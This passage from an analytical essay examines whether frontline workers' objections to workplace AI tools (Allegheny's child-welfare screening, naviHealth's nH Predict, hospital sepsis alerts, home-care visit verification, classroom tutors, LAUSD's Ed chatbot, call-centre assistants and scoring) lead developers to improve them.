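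Workers may also have influenced the decision to drop the prediction of repeat reports. They described separated parents who repeatedly reported each other during custody disputes, which raised the score without any new danger to the child. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives a similar reason for dropping the prediction but does not say that workers suggested it. The problem remained after the change because the tool still used past reports as an input, and these raised the score.

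Critics are at least as likely as workers to have caused the removal of public-assistance records. Virginia Eubanks criticised the Allegheny tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018), and the county issued a response. Some workers also thought it unfair to count a family's use of public services against them. The timing fits both explanations but does not show that either group caused the change.

The rules around the tool have also changed. The county says its leaders drove those changes, with some input from frontline staff and its own data analyses. It has also commissioned evaluations and opened its offices and records to outside researchers, which few agencies do. Much of the evidence about the tool's faults exists because of that openness, which also lets the county learn without waiting for workers to refuse the tool.

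The county does not always accept what researchers report hearing from its workers. In its 2024 paper, the county acknowledges that staff felt pressured and thought their feedback was discounted. But it presents sceptical reactions mainly as a gap between perception and reality, and notes that workers drew inaccurate conclusions about how the tool worked. Some workers did, but the county had chosen to tell them very little about it.

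The workers also had a more basic objection that better explanations would not answer. They have to decide whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts whether a court will remove the child within two years. Some workers found the two-year prediction useful, but others thought it answered the wrong question for a hotline. One pointed out that investigating a family makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child. The tool still predicted removal in 2021, after five years of use.

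### Colorado's voluntary rule

There is little evidence that Allegheny's experience persuaded the Colorado developers to make consultation voluntary. Grimon and Mills describe the Larimer tool as similar to the earlier ones in Allegheny and Douglas, but they don't credit the voluntary rule to either. Douglas County already treated its score as advisory before the Larimer trial began, so Larimer may have followed Douglas's approach.

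Colorado law is a more direct explanation. An agency needs evidence other than an algorithm's score to investigate a family, and it must investigate certain allegations however low the score. Even if a child has a long history and a score of 20, the agency should not investigate unless the new report describes abuse or neglect as the law defines them. A strict threshold would therefore have conflicted with the law. State rules also required teams to make these decisions together, whatever tool the county bought.

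Unlike Allegheny's designers, Larimer's left the current allegation out of their tool, partly because the text of new reports does not reach the state servers that calculate the score. The agency also wanted staff to keep a source of information that the tool lacked. Grimon and Mills think leaving the allegation out helped because workers knew exactly what they had to add. Allegheny's staff had asked for their tool to include the allegation, and it partly does. If Grimon and Mills are right, whether a tool includes the allegation may matter less than whether workers know what it includes.

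The trial gave the developers evidence that their tool worked, and other agencies have since adopted it, but the trial doesn't show that Larimer's voluntary rule made the developers improve the tool. Little money was at stake in any one county. Grimon and Mills put the cost of building and introducing the tool at about $280,000 over two years, and maintenance at $15,000 a year after that.

In 2022, Oregon dropped a tool for child-abuse cases rather than redesigning it. Grimon and Mills cite the decision as an example of states holding back over concerns about embedded bias. Like the objections to Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, those concerns are about the people being scored, not the staff who use the score. Withdrawing a tool also takes away whatever help it gave the staff, and the developer learns which objection ended the project but not what the staff would have wanted instead.

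## Care coordinators, nurses and home care aides

Doctors could leave Epic's sepsis alerts unread, but most people who work in health care are not doctors. Nurses and therapists have less prestige and lower pay than doctors, and home care aides have even less of both. Comparing these groups keeps the industry roughly constant while status varies.

### naviHealth's predicted stays

Many older Americans get Medicare coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. When one of them leaves hospital for a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. Several insurers have hired the company naviHealth to manage these stays. UnitedHealth Group, which owns one of those insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial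 case* in Becker's. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares each patient with past ones to estimate, among other things, how many days the patient will stay.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use the estimate. About 1,500 care coordinators, all licensed nurses or therapists, review continuing stays. They can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, the only doctors who can end coverage. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the date of each review, though the company says they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

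Officially, a coordinator has more authority than a call screener in Allegheny County, and can keep a patient in care past the predicted date without asking a supervisor. The dispute is about what happens to coordinators who keep patients longer.

Ars Technica, drawing on documents that the news site STAT obtained, reports that naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted length, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

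A 1% margin on a predicted stay of 16.6 days is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient separately, coordinators could use hardly any judgement. If it applied to a coordinator's average, one patient's extra days would have to be offset by shorter stays for other patients. For a coordinator with 20 patients predicted to stay 17 days each, the margin would be 3.4 days out of 340, so one patient staying four extra days would exceed it unless somebody else left early. Kawakami and colleagues describe child-abuse hotline staff who had a similar "budget" for disagreeing with their tool.

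In internal messages from 2021 that STAT (2023) obtained, some employees complained that people above them were overruling their attempts to pay for longer stays, including for patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. One wrote that this was still happening.

UnitedHealth Group denies that it used the software to refuse care. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*). In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. One case that Ross and Herman reported for STAT is hard to reconcile with that claim. Two days before naviHealth stopped paying for a patient named Walter, a medical director cited her predicted stay of 16.6 days when arguing that she no longer qualified.

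Even if the company's description of its rules is accurate, coordinators could still be under pressure. A coordinator who cannot deny care can still send a case to a doctor on the day the software suggests, and a target gives the coordinator a reason to do so.

### What moved naviHealth, and what didn't

If STAT's documents are accurate, naviHealth was holding case managers to a 3% margin the year after staff objected and narrowed it to 1% the following year, so the objections achieved nothing. The company must have known about the problem because its own employees had described it, whereas the failure-loop argument would imply that it didn't know.

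A better explanation is that the tool still served the company that paid for it. UnitedHealth Group owned the developer, employed the coordinators and paid for the patients' care, so an early discharge that a nurse considered a mistake also saved the group money. naviHealth boasted on its website of saving insurers money, KFF Health News noted. Duke University's health system was likewise developer, buyer and employer when it built Sepsis Watch, but a missed case of sepsis harmed one of its own patients. An organisation in all three roles can easily hear from workers, but whether it acts on what they say depends on who bears the consequences of an error.

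naviHealth did make one change. Since 2019, staff reviewing requests for nursing-home care before admission had run an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director. In May 2023 they stopped. UnitedHealth Group gave no reason, but the timing is suggestive. STAT had published its first investigation in March, and in April the federal government issued a rule that, from 2024, required insurers to base these decisions on each patient's own circumstances. The patients' lawsuit can't explain the change because they filed it six months later. Coordinators still use the tool to schedule reviews once a patient has been admitted.

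Appeals should be a good source of information about wrong decisions, since each one produces a second opinion, but few patients appeal. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports the lawsuit's allegation that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the algorithm's error rate, although it is often quoted as such. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten.

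An insurer can also use appeals to protect its denials. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that a Senate investigation of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) discussed a proposed machine-learning tool to flag likely appeals. Staff could use such a tool to review doubtful cases again, or to see which denials patients will accept.

The lawsuit, which families filed in November 2023, has revealed more information than the appeals. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set the 1% target and disciplined and dismissed staff who strayed from the predictions. A separate *Complaint* (2023) alleges the same about Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth. Both complaints take the target from STAT's reporting, so they don't corroborate that reporting. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the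 allegation outright.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions. The families could therefore win or lose regardless of how accurate the predictions were. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) also seeks damages for overpaying for their insurance. A large award would give the company a reason to change how it uses nH Predict, but it wouldn't show the developers which estimates to fix.

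The evidence about coordinators may be more useful. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) rejected that argument in March. It required the company to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. The company must also produce documents about the tool's purpose and design, but not its source code or data.

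Even these documents may not show whether naviHealth dismissed people for departing from the predictions. According to a manager's declaration that UnitedHealth Group filed, personnel records generally give only a broad code for a dismissal, such as "involuntary", and leave out managers' notes. An employer that doesn't record why it dismissed a coordinator will also have trouble learning from the dismissal.

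The same order cites the Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer adopted the new contractor and its software together, it's impossible to tell from this figure how much of the rise the software caused.

No court has yet decided whether the targets existed. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. In September the judge extended one earlier deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others.

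High status didn't help the doctors and other clinicians treating these patients either. One person who described several insurers' early cut-offs to KFF Health News said the patient's own medical staff had disagreed in every case. The staff could recommend a longer stay but had no authority over payment.

### Nurses and the power to override

In hospitals, nurses often see the same kinds of alert as doctors but have less freedom to dismiss them. Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2023) describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received an alert that a leukaemia patient might have sepsis. She thought it was wrong because leukaemia, like sepsis, can raise the white blood cell count. The hospital's protocol called for a blood test. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline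 if she was wrong, so she drew the blood.

Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these nurses, 17% said they could override the decision, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns against some uses of AI in hospitals, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is a poor guide to how common the problem is, but better evidence that hospitals' rules on overrides vary.

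Requiring permission also reduces what a developer can learn. Beebe drew the blood despite disagreeing, so the log recorded no override, and a developer reading it would see only a nurse who had followed the protocol. The developer would hear only about disagreements that a nurse had time to raise and a doctor was willing to support.

Nurses have even less opportunity to override staffing software. Some hospitals calculate an acuity score, an estimate of how much care each patient needs, and use it to decide how many nurses to put on a shift. In a 2024 survey by the same union, about half the nurses said their employer used such software, and 69% of those said its scores didn't match their own assessments. A nurse who thinks a score is far too low can still have nobody to share the work with, because the schedule is set before the shift starts and somebody else controls it.

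Unions have started to bargain over these tools. After nearly 15,000 New York City nurses went on strike in January 2026, the New York State Nurses Association announced that their new contracts with hospitals included safeguards on AI. Such terms can make it safer for a nurse to disagree with a tool, even if the prestige of nursing stays the same. But software companies don't sign these contracts, so a company will learn from a nurse's objection only if the hospital passes it on or stops paying for the tool.

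### Home care aides

Home care aides help elderly and disabled people wash, eat and keep house. In a review, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found only nine studies that presented technology to support aides. Kawakami and colleagues report that in seven of the nine, aides were just one of several groups of potential users. None of the studies included a long-term evaluation of how the technology affected aides.

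The lack of long-term studies fits the claim that tools can fail these workers without anyone noticing, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because so few tools exist that could have failed. Some evidence comes from care robots, which developers generally designed for the person receiving care. One review of 27 papers, cited by Kawakami and colleagues, found that the robots' effectiveness was mixed and that they could add to caregivers' workload, because somebody has to operate and maintain them.

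Aides are more likely to encounter software that manages them. Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2025) studied aides' views of AI in home care, including algorithms that match aides with clients. Aides worried that the algorithms left out personality, compassion and empathy, which affect whether an aide and a client get along. Some also feared losing what little contact they had with their agency.

That second fear is directly relevant to what developers can learn. An aide who turns down a client over the phone can explain that the last aide left because of a dog, or that the client needs someone who speaks Cantonese. If the aide can only decline a shift in an app, the developer gets the refusal without the reason. The aides were describing what they expected or feared, though, and the study didn't measure whether matching got worse.

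Agencies could learn a lot by asking aides. A nurse told the labour researcher Paul Osterman that aides notice when something about a client changes "but are not taken seriously". Osterman heard insurers, agency executives and policymakers praise aides as wonderful people and then belittle their skills.

### Checking in by phone

Many aides can't avoid electronic visit verification, which is monitoring software and need not involve any AI. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires it for personal care and home health visits paid for by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. For each visit, the system must record who provided and received the care, the type of service, the date, the place, and the start and end times. Aides commonly check in and out with a phone app that captures their location, though the law doesn't specify GPS and some systems use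 the client's landline.

An error can reach an aide's pay in a few steps:

1. The phone has no signal, the aide forgets to check out, or the app places the aide outside the area it accepts for that client.
2. The system flags the visit or has no complete record of it.
3. Someone has to correct the entry by hand, often after getting the aide or the client to confirm what happened.
4. Until then, the agency's claim may not match a verified visit, and Medicaid or its contractor may refuse to pay it.
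5. The agency or payroll company holds back the aide's wages for the visit, or pays them late.

An employer owes wages for hours worked whether or not an app recorded them, but the aide has to notice the shortfall and claim the missing pay. *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), Alexandra Mateescu's report for the research institute Data & Society, describes the extra work and pay problems these systems created for aides and their clients.

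An aide who refused to check in would lose pay, but the software company would lose almost nothing. States that don't comply with the law lose some of their federal Medicaid funding, so they have to buy a system of some kind. A mandate also protected the Pennsylvania sentencing commission's tool whether or not judges used it, but judges lost no pay by ignoring the note.

Complaints did have some effect. Both aides and disabled people objected to the tracking, since a record of where an aide is usually shows where the client is too. In 2018 Congress postponed the first deadline by a year, and federal officials later allowed states to exempt aides who live with their clients. These concessions changed who had to use the software and when, but did not fix its errors.

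California first let aides in its main home care programme report their hours and location on an electronic timesheet, without GPS. Federal officials decided that this didn't satisfy the law, so in July 2023 the state began requiring aides who don't live with their clients to check in and out electronically, with their location recorded when they start and finish work in the client's home.

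## Teachers and classroom software bought by districts

Home care aides lose pay if they refuse to check in electronically, but some teachers have been able to stop using classroom software that didn't work for them. Kawakami and colleagues argue that these refusals rarely improve the next product, because the developer and the school district blame the teachers. The teachers' case is therefore a good test of whether a developer learns anything when lower-status workers refuse its tool.

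In the United States, companies sell AI teaching software to schools and to districts, the local bodies that run public schools. Kawakami and colleagues report that teachers may have little say in the choice, and that developers have consulted district administrators instead of teachers. But teachers have to fit the software into a lesson, notice which pupils are stuck and catch those who have opened another website.

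### Tutors that teach one pupil at a time

An intelligent tutoring system takes a pupil through problems step by step and adapts to what the pupil seems to know. Several reviews indicate that these systems can improve learning compared with ordinary teaching. In courses built around Cognitive Tutors, one family of these systems, pupils spend about 40% of the time on the software, according to *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026). It also reports that the tutors freed teachers to help individuals but made it hard to monitor a whole class. MITili's *In Computer-Directed Learning Environments, teachers remain an important part of the equation* recounts how researchers who watched teachers use a Cognitive Tutor quickly realised that the teacher played a critical part, though the software's designers had given teachers little role.

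Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven interviewed ten middle-school maths teachers for *Intelligent tutors as teachers' aides* (2017), nine of whom had taught with a tutoring system. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (2019) describes the interviews more fully. The researchers asked five of the teachers what superpowers would help them do their jobs. All five wanted to see a pupil's reasoning from one line of working to the next. Four wanted eyes in the back of their heads, because some pupils left the tutor for other websites when they thought nobody was watching.

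The reports that came with tutoring systems typically gave the probability that a pupil had mastered each skill. The teachers ranked knowing this below most of the other abilities they commonly wished for. They also wanted to freeze every screen while they explained something to the whole class, and to adapt the tutor when it rejected the notation they taught.

Many of these complaints arise because the tutor lets each pupil work at a different speed. Teachers have to keep a class at roughly the same point so that pupils can discuss the work and learn from each other. Better individual pacing makes this harder, so more accurate predictions of what a pupil knows would not solve the problem.

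The clearest example of teachers giving up tutoring software is a two-year project with 16 secondary-school maths teachers, which Utterberg Modén, Tallvid and colleagues (2021) describe in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. The teachers introduced a digital textbook with a built-in tutor and worked with the researchers to analyse how it affected their work. They ran into conflicts over how predictable lessons were, who did which part of the teaching and who was accountable for it, and between individual and collective learning. All 16 tried to resolve these conflicts but eventually felt compelled to abandon the tutor.

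These teachers must have been interested in the tutor, given how long they spent trying to make it work. Kawakami and colleagues do not say what its developer did afterwards, so this case neither confirms nor refutes their prediction that abandoning one tutor is unlikely to improve the next.

### Why teachers get the blame

Kawakami and colleagues base the claim that teachers get the blame partly on a 2016 book by the education researcher Neil Selwyn. But Selwyn is criticising "enthusiastic academic commentators", among others, and what commentators write is weak evidence of what a software company concludes when a school stops using its product.

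How companies measure use may encourage the same conclusion. Vendors recommend a "dosage", meaning how often and how long a pupil should use a product. When pupils fall short, the natural question is why teachers aren't following the instructions. One person quoted in Education Week's *Ed-Tech Usage Levels Are Low* (2019) said this was difficult to fix "unless you have a very disciplined staff".

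Sometimes the vendor is right that pupils need to use the product more. In *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, Oreopoulos reports on trials that helped teachers use Khan Academy, an online service with lessons and exercises. Test scores improved in elementary schools but stayed flat or fell in middle schools, apparently because pupils there had less time to practise. In Arlington, where chance largely determined which teacher a pupil had, scores rose in classes whose teachers arranged enough practice. Oreopoulos concludes that the programme needs at least an hour a week.

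A teacher can therefore be the reason software fails to help without being at fault, because the hour has to come out of a timetable that somebody else may control. A developer could respond by telling teachers to find the time or by designing something that works in 20 minutes.

### Licences that nobody uses

School software goes unused so often that, if being ignored were enough to discipline developers, it should have improved a great deal. Stanhope and Rectanus, who worked for a company that tracks software use, found that pupils never used 36.6% of the licences that dozens of schools had paid for, and used another 28.2% too little to reach even a quarter of the target set by the vendor or district. EdTechReview's *Ever wonder how much EdTech never gets used?*, which appears to describe the same data, puts the share of licences that fully met their targets at 5%.

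Other estimates vary widely. Glimpse K12, another company that measures school spending, examined 200,000 licences at 275 schools in 2017–18 and found that 67% went unused (eSchool News, *Wasted spending in K-12*, 2019). LearnPlatform, which Rectanus led, put the figure at 27% in 2019 (Kronk, *27% of Edtech Product Licenses Go Unused*, 2019). A third company, BrightBytes, found that pupils used 98% of licences for less than ten hours between assessments.

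All these companies had a commercial reason to draw attention to waste. An unused licence is also not always a rejection, because a district may buy one for every pupil when only some need it. But even by the lowest estimate, more than a quarter of licences went unused.

LearnPlatform's 27% is lower than the earlier 36.6%, possibly because districts managed their licences better and pupils used more of them. Rectanus told EdWeek Market Brief, for *More Than $1 Billion in K-12 Ed-Tech Licensing Fees Go to Waste*, that the schools and districts on its platform were "actively looking at improving implementation". The figure could therefore have fallen without vendors changing the software.

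There are several plausible reasons why vendors have had so little to fear from non-use:

- The district pays for access. If it buys licences for several years at once, the vendor gets the same money whether or not pupils log in, and the district may have forgotten the teachers' objections by the time it decides whether to renew.
- Each unused licence is cheap. Glimpse K12 put the waste at about $2 million across its 275 schools, which comes to roughly $15 per unused licence. Finding out why one class stopped using a product could easily cost more than the district would save.
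- Districts and researchers judge the software by what pupils learn. Kawakami and colleagues point out that evaluations rarely consider teachers' experiences, so a product can raise test scores while making a teacher's job harder, and still count as a success.
- Results can leave out the pupils who didn't use it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pupils meet the usage target and gain ten points on a test, while the other 950 gain nothing. A vendor that reports only on the 50 can advertise a ten-point gain, although the average gain for the district is half a point. Even the ten points may be misleading if keener pupils use the software more.

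The last practice would also make non-use seem like a reason to promote the product. A district that sees a ten-point gain among regular users may conclude that it should get more pupils to use the software, even though the 950 who stopped might have had good reasons.

### Los Angeles's "Ed"

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the country, launched a chatbot called Ed, depicted as an animated sun. The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promoted it as a personal assistant that could answer questions about grades and tests in several languages and help improve pupils' results. It was also supposed to tell pupils what was for lunch and wake them in the morning.

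Teachers seem to have had little influence over the purchase. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, report that top district leaders were invited to meet the head of the developer, AllHere, in January 2023, months before the school board approved a $6.2 million contract. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails* reports that the district told reporters it had run a competitive process and considered three companies.

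In *LA Unified faces criticism after collapse of splashy AI tool “Ed”* (Chapman, 2024), Dan Chang, a maths teacher who was running for the school board, said the chatbot Ed mostly gave parents general information they could find elsewhere on the district's website. He would have preferred AI that analysed pupils' test results to help teachers plan lessons. The chatbot closed for reasons unrelated to his opinion.

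Ed went offline in June, three months after its launch, because AllHere had run short of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district said nobody was left to supervise the chatbot. The district had already paid $3 million, about half the price of a five-year contract. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and in November prosecutors charged its founder with fraud.

The most serious warning came from Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineering director whom AllHere had laid off in April. He said he had told district officials that the chatbot handled pupils' records in ways that probably broke the district's own privacy rules. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that the news site The 74 published his account and that the district's inspector general opened an inquiry. Pupils and teachers could not have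 discovered this problem by using the chatbot, and a decision to ignore it would not have alerted anyone to the problem.

Ed shut down too early to show whether teachers' indifference would eventually have mattered. The district had planned to start with 100 priority schools, but it never fully deployed the chatbot, Education Week (2026) reports. AllHere could not apply any lessons to a later product, so the lessons that matter are those the district learned as a buyer.

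Carvalho promised a task force that would report in about three months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Carvalho will appoint task force after collapse of company* (2024). Days after the shutdown, the school board voted to build another AI tool, a public website for data on school budgets and pupils' results. One of its sponsors, Tanya Ortiz Franklin, said the district could apply what it had learned from dealing with AI vendors.

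Experts interviewed by Education Week (2024) said the district had not clearly defined the problem Ed was supposed to solve, had chosen an inexperienced company and had set too ambitious a timetable. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) mostly collected advice about vetting companies and protecting data. Such checks might keep a district from hiring another company that is about to collapse, but a solvent company can also sell it something teachers don't need. Advice from Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, would address the second problem. She suggested trying a tool with a small group first and asking the people who will use it.

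The district could have learned this from the project it announced in 2013 to give every pupil an iPad, which faltered after a slow rollout, too little training for teachers and low use in classrooms. Ten years later it bought a chatbot from a company with little experience, and the chatbot still had to be built from scratch.

Since then, parents have had a more visible effect on district policy than teachers. In April 2026 the board responded to parents' concerns by limiting screen time in every grade. Carvalho resigned in June. The FBI had searched his home and office in February, and sources told the Los Angeles Times that the search was related to the AllHere contract. He denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he left. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that district officials announced in September that they had blocked all generative AI tools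 on pupils' laptops and tablets, which surprised parents and the school board. The district had reversed its policy on AI, but officials were still making big decisions about classroom technology without preparing the people affected.

### Software that depends on teachers' approval

Some of the best evidence against the failure-loop article's bleaker conclusions comes from earlier work by Holstein, one of its co-writers. After the interviews, he, McLaren and Aleven worked with teachers to design Lumilo, smart glasses that show a teacher which pupils are struggling or off task. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) reports a field study in which pupils learned more when teachers and AI tutors worked together in this way.

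The design process also revealed objections that a list of teachers' requests would have missed. Teachers had asked to know which pupils were making careless errors, but when the researchers showed them a mock-up that did this, every teacher in that round was very uncomfortable with a computer judging a pupil's motivation. Teachers had also wanted help dividing their time between pupils, but they rejected software that would tell them to move on to someone else.

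Even so, the researchers limited the first prototype to showing information and left out the controls teachers wanted for customising or overriding the tutor.

Since 2018, Carnegie Learning has offered teachers who use its MATHia tutor a companion app, LiveLab, which helps them see which students need attention. Research cited by Kawakami and colleagues is therefore too sweeping when it describes teacher-focused AI as largely confined to prototypes. Researchers were already describing how tutors changed teachers' work in the mid-1990s, more than 20 years before LiveLab, and there is no sign that teachers forced Carnegie Learning to build it by refusing to use MATHia.

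Teachers have more power over the developers of lesson-planning assistants, at least while they choose these tools for themselves. A teacher who dislikes one can go back to planning by hand or try a competitor without asking the district. If teachers pay for the assistant, the developer loses money when they leave. If it is free, the developer may still need satisfied teachers to persuade a district to buy a paid version. Repeat use and paid renewals would be better evidence of teachers' approval than the number of sign-ups, which includes everyone who tried the assistant once and gave up.

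Teachers have the same status whether they are using a lesson-planning assistant they chose or a tutor the district bought. If developers of the assistants respond faster to teachers' complaints, the likeliest reason is that they depend on teachers' custom. That advantage could disappear once a district buys the assistant for everyone. Districts can also restrict which tools teachers choose. Los Angeles's block covers pupils' devices, but the district is also reconsidering how teachers use AI, according to Dale (2026), in *How will LAUSD students use AI?*

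## Call-centre agents and software engineers

In one well-documented case, call-centre agents could ignore everything their AI tool suggested, while from 2025 several technology companies required their software engineers to use AI. These examples suggest that status doesn't decide who can refuse an AI tool, since call-centre agents earn less than software engineers and have much less prestige.

### Suggested replies that agents could ignore

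*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large business software company. Most worked in the Philippines. They earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that the bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay.

The company began giving agents an AI assistant in 2020, and the data cover 1,636 agents who received it. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. During a chat, it suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only agents saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore.

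Only two people trained agents to use the assistant, so colleagues in the same office started at different times. This let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Managers chose who started first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

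The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that such tools can disrupt how top agents work.

Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average. Those with more than a year's experience started at about 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. All groups followed more suggestions over time, and the experienced agents caught up within five months. The increase also appears when Brynjolfsson and colleagues track individual agents, so it didn't come only from sceptics leaving.

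They compare these figures with those from a study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which software developers used 27% to 46% of its suggestions. Accepting a line of code is not quite the same as sending a suggested reply, but the comparison gives no sign that call-centre agents, the lower-status workers, felt less able to reject suggestions.

The agents' freedom had limits, because an agent who wrote every reply from scratch might miss the speed targets and lose part of a bonus. But the bonus also rewarded successful chats, so following a bad suggestion could cost an agent money too. The hotline staff in Allegheny County felt a different pressure, because their managers looked at how often the staff disagreed with the tool.

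The arrangement also suited the employer, because customers were less likely to receive a wrong answer when a person checked each message. The agents' freedom therefore owed little to their bargaining power, and an employer that came to trust the software more could take that freedom away.

### Learning from results instead of refusals

The developer trained the assistant on past chats labelled with results, including whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by the company's best agents. If those agents usually asked two questions before proposing a fix, and their chats ended sooner, the assistant would become more likely to suggest the same questions to a novice.

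A developer working this way can find a bad suggestion even if nobody rejects it, because chats that use it tend to run longer or fail. Missing outcomes are also less of a problem than in bail decisions, because when hundreds of customers can't log in, different agents try different replies and the developer can compare the results.

The method requires agents to keep writing some replies themselves. If the company had made them send every suggestion, new chats would have contained little except the assistant's wording. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this concern about the best agents, who followed more and more suggestions even though the quality of their chats suffered slightly. Here, agents' freedom to ignore the tool gives the developer better replies to learn from, whether or not it threatens the developer's income.

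The study shows that the assistant worked, but it doesn't show that the assistant improved over time. Agents who started using it later, and so had a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

The training data also reflected what the employer measured. If a suggestion had shortened chats but made the work more exhausting, the developer would still have labelled it a success. Agents did benefit in other ways, since customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit.

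### Software that scores every call

Other call-centre software evaluates the agents. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but AI can now score all of them, often using sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of a conversation. The manager who receives the score may be free to disregard it, but the agent can only ask for a correction.

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres. Of those surveyed, 81.3% were subject to constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Union representatives interviewed at eight call centres said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. If variable pay made up 20% to 40% of the total, as at the software company, the change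 could reach 8% to 16% of an agent's total pay. The Chinese medical-device company fined staff about 2% of their pay for missing an AI quota.

Whether agents can contest a score depends on where they work. Some can ask a manager to review a call that scored badly, while others find a review hard to get. Many managers seem to have a limited understanding of how the software works. Some agents' scores dropped without explanation after their employer introduced it. Managers and developers assured them that it analysed only the technical content of a call, but many agents suspected that it was sensitive to accents. The interviews can't show whether this is true, and the agents doubt the developers and employers who could check.

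Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the tools where workers could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. This shows that reviews make scoring seem fairer, but not that they make the scores more accurate. A developer could learn from the corrections only if the call centre passed them on.

Agents also need to know that they can object. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) surveyed its telecoms and financial services members in 2024. According to the CWU's *T&FS* page on artificial intelligence, 79.3% were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

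At Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises people on wills and estates, an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The Co-op calls the AI a support tool that makes no decisions. That may be true for its managers, but an anonymous worker described "being monitored absolutely every word that you say".

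Some systems also enforce a script. An article republished by Portside reports that call-grading software often fails workers who depart from the script. Suppose a caller has already tried the first three steps. An agent who skips them may solve the problem sooner but fail the grading. If agents learn to read the steps out anyway in order to pass, scores will rise and the developer will have no reason to suspect that the script wastes callers' time.

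Complaining in public can be risky. CWA's *Call Center Workers File Charges Over Company Retaliation* describes two workers at Concentrix, a large outsourcing firm, who lost their jobs after a news article quoted them on AI monitoring. The union alleges that the company illegally fired them.

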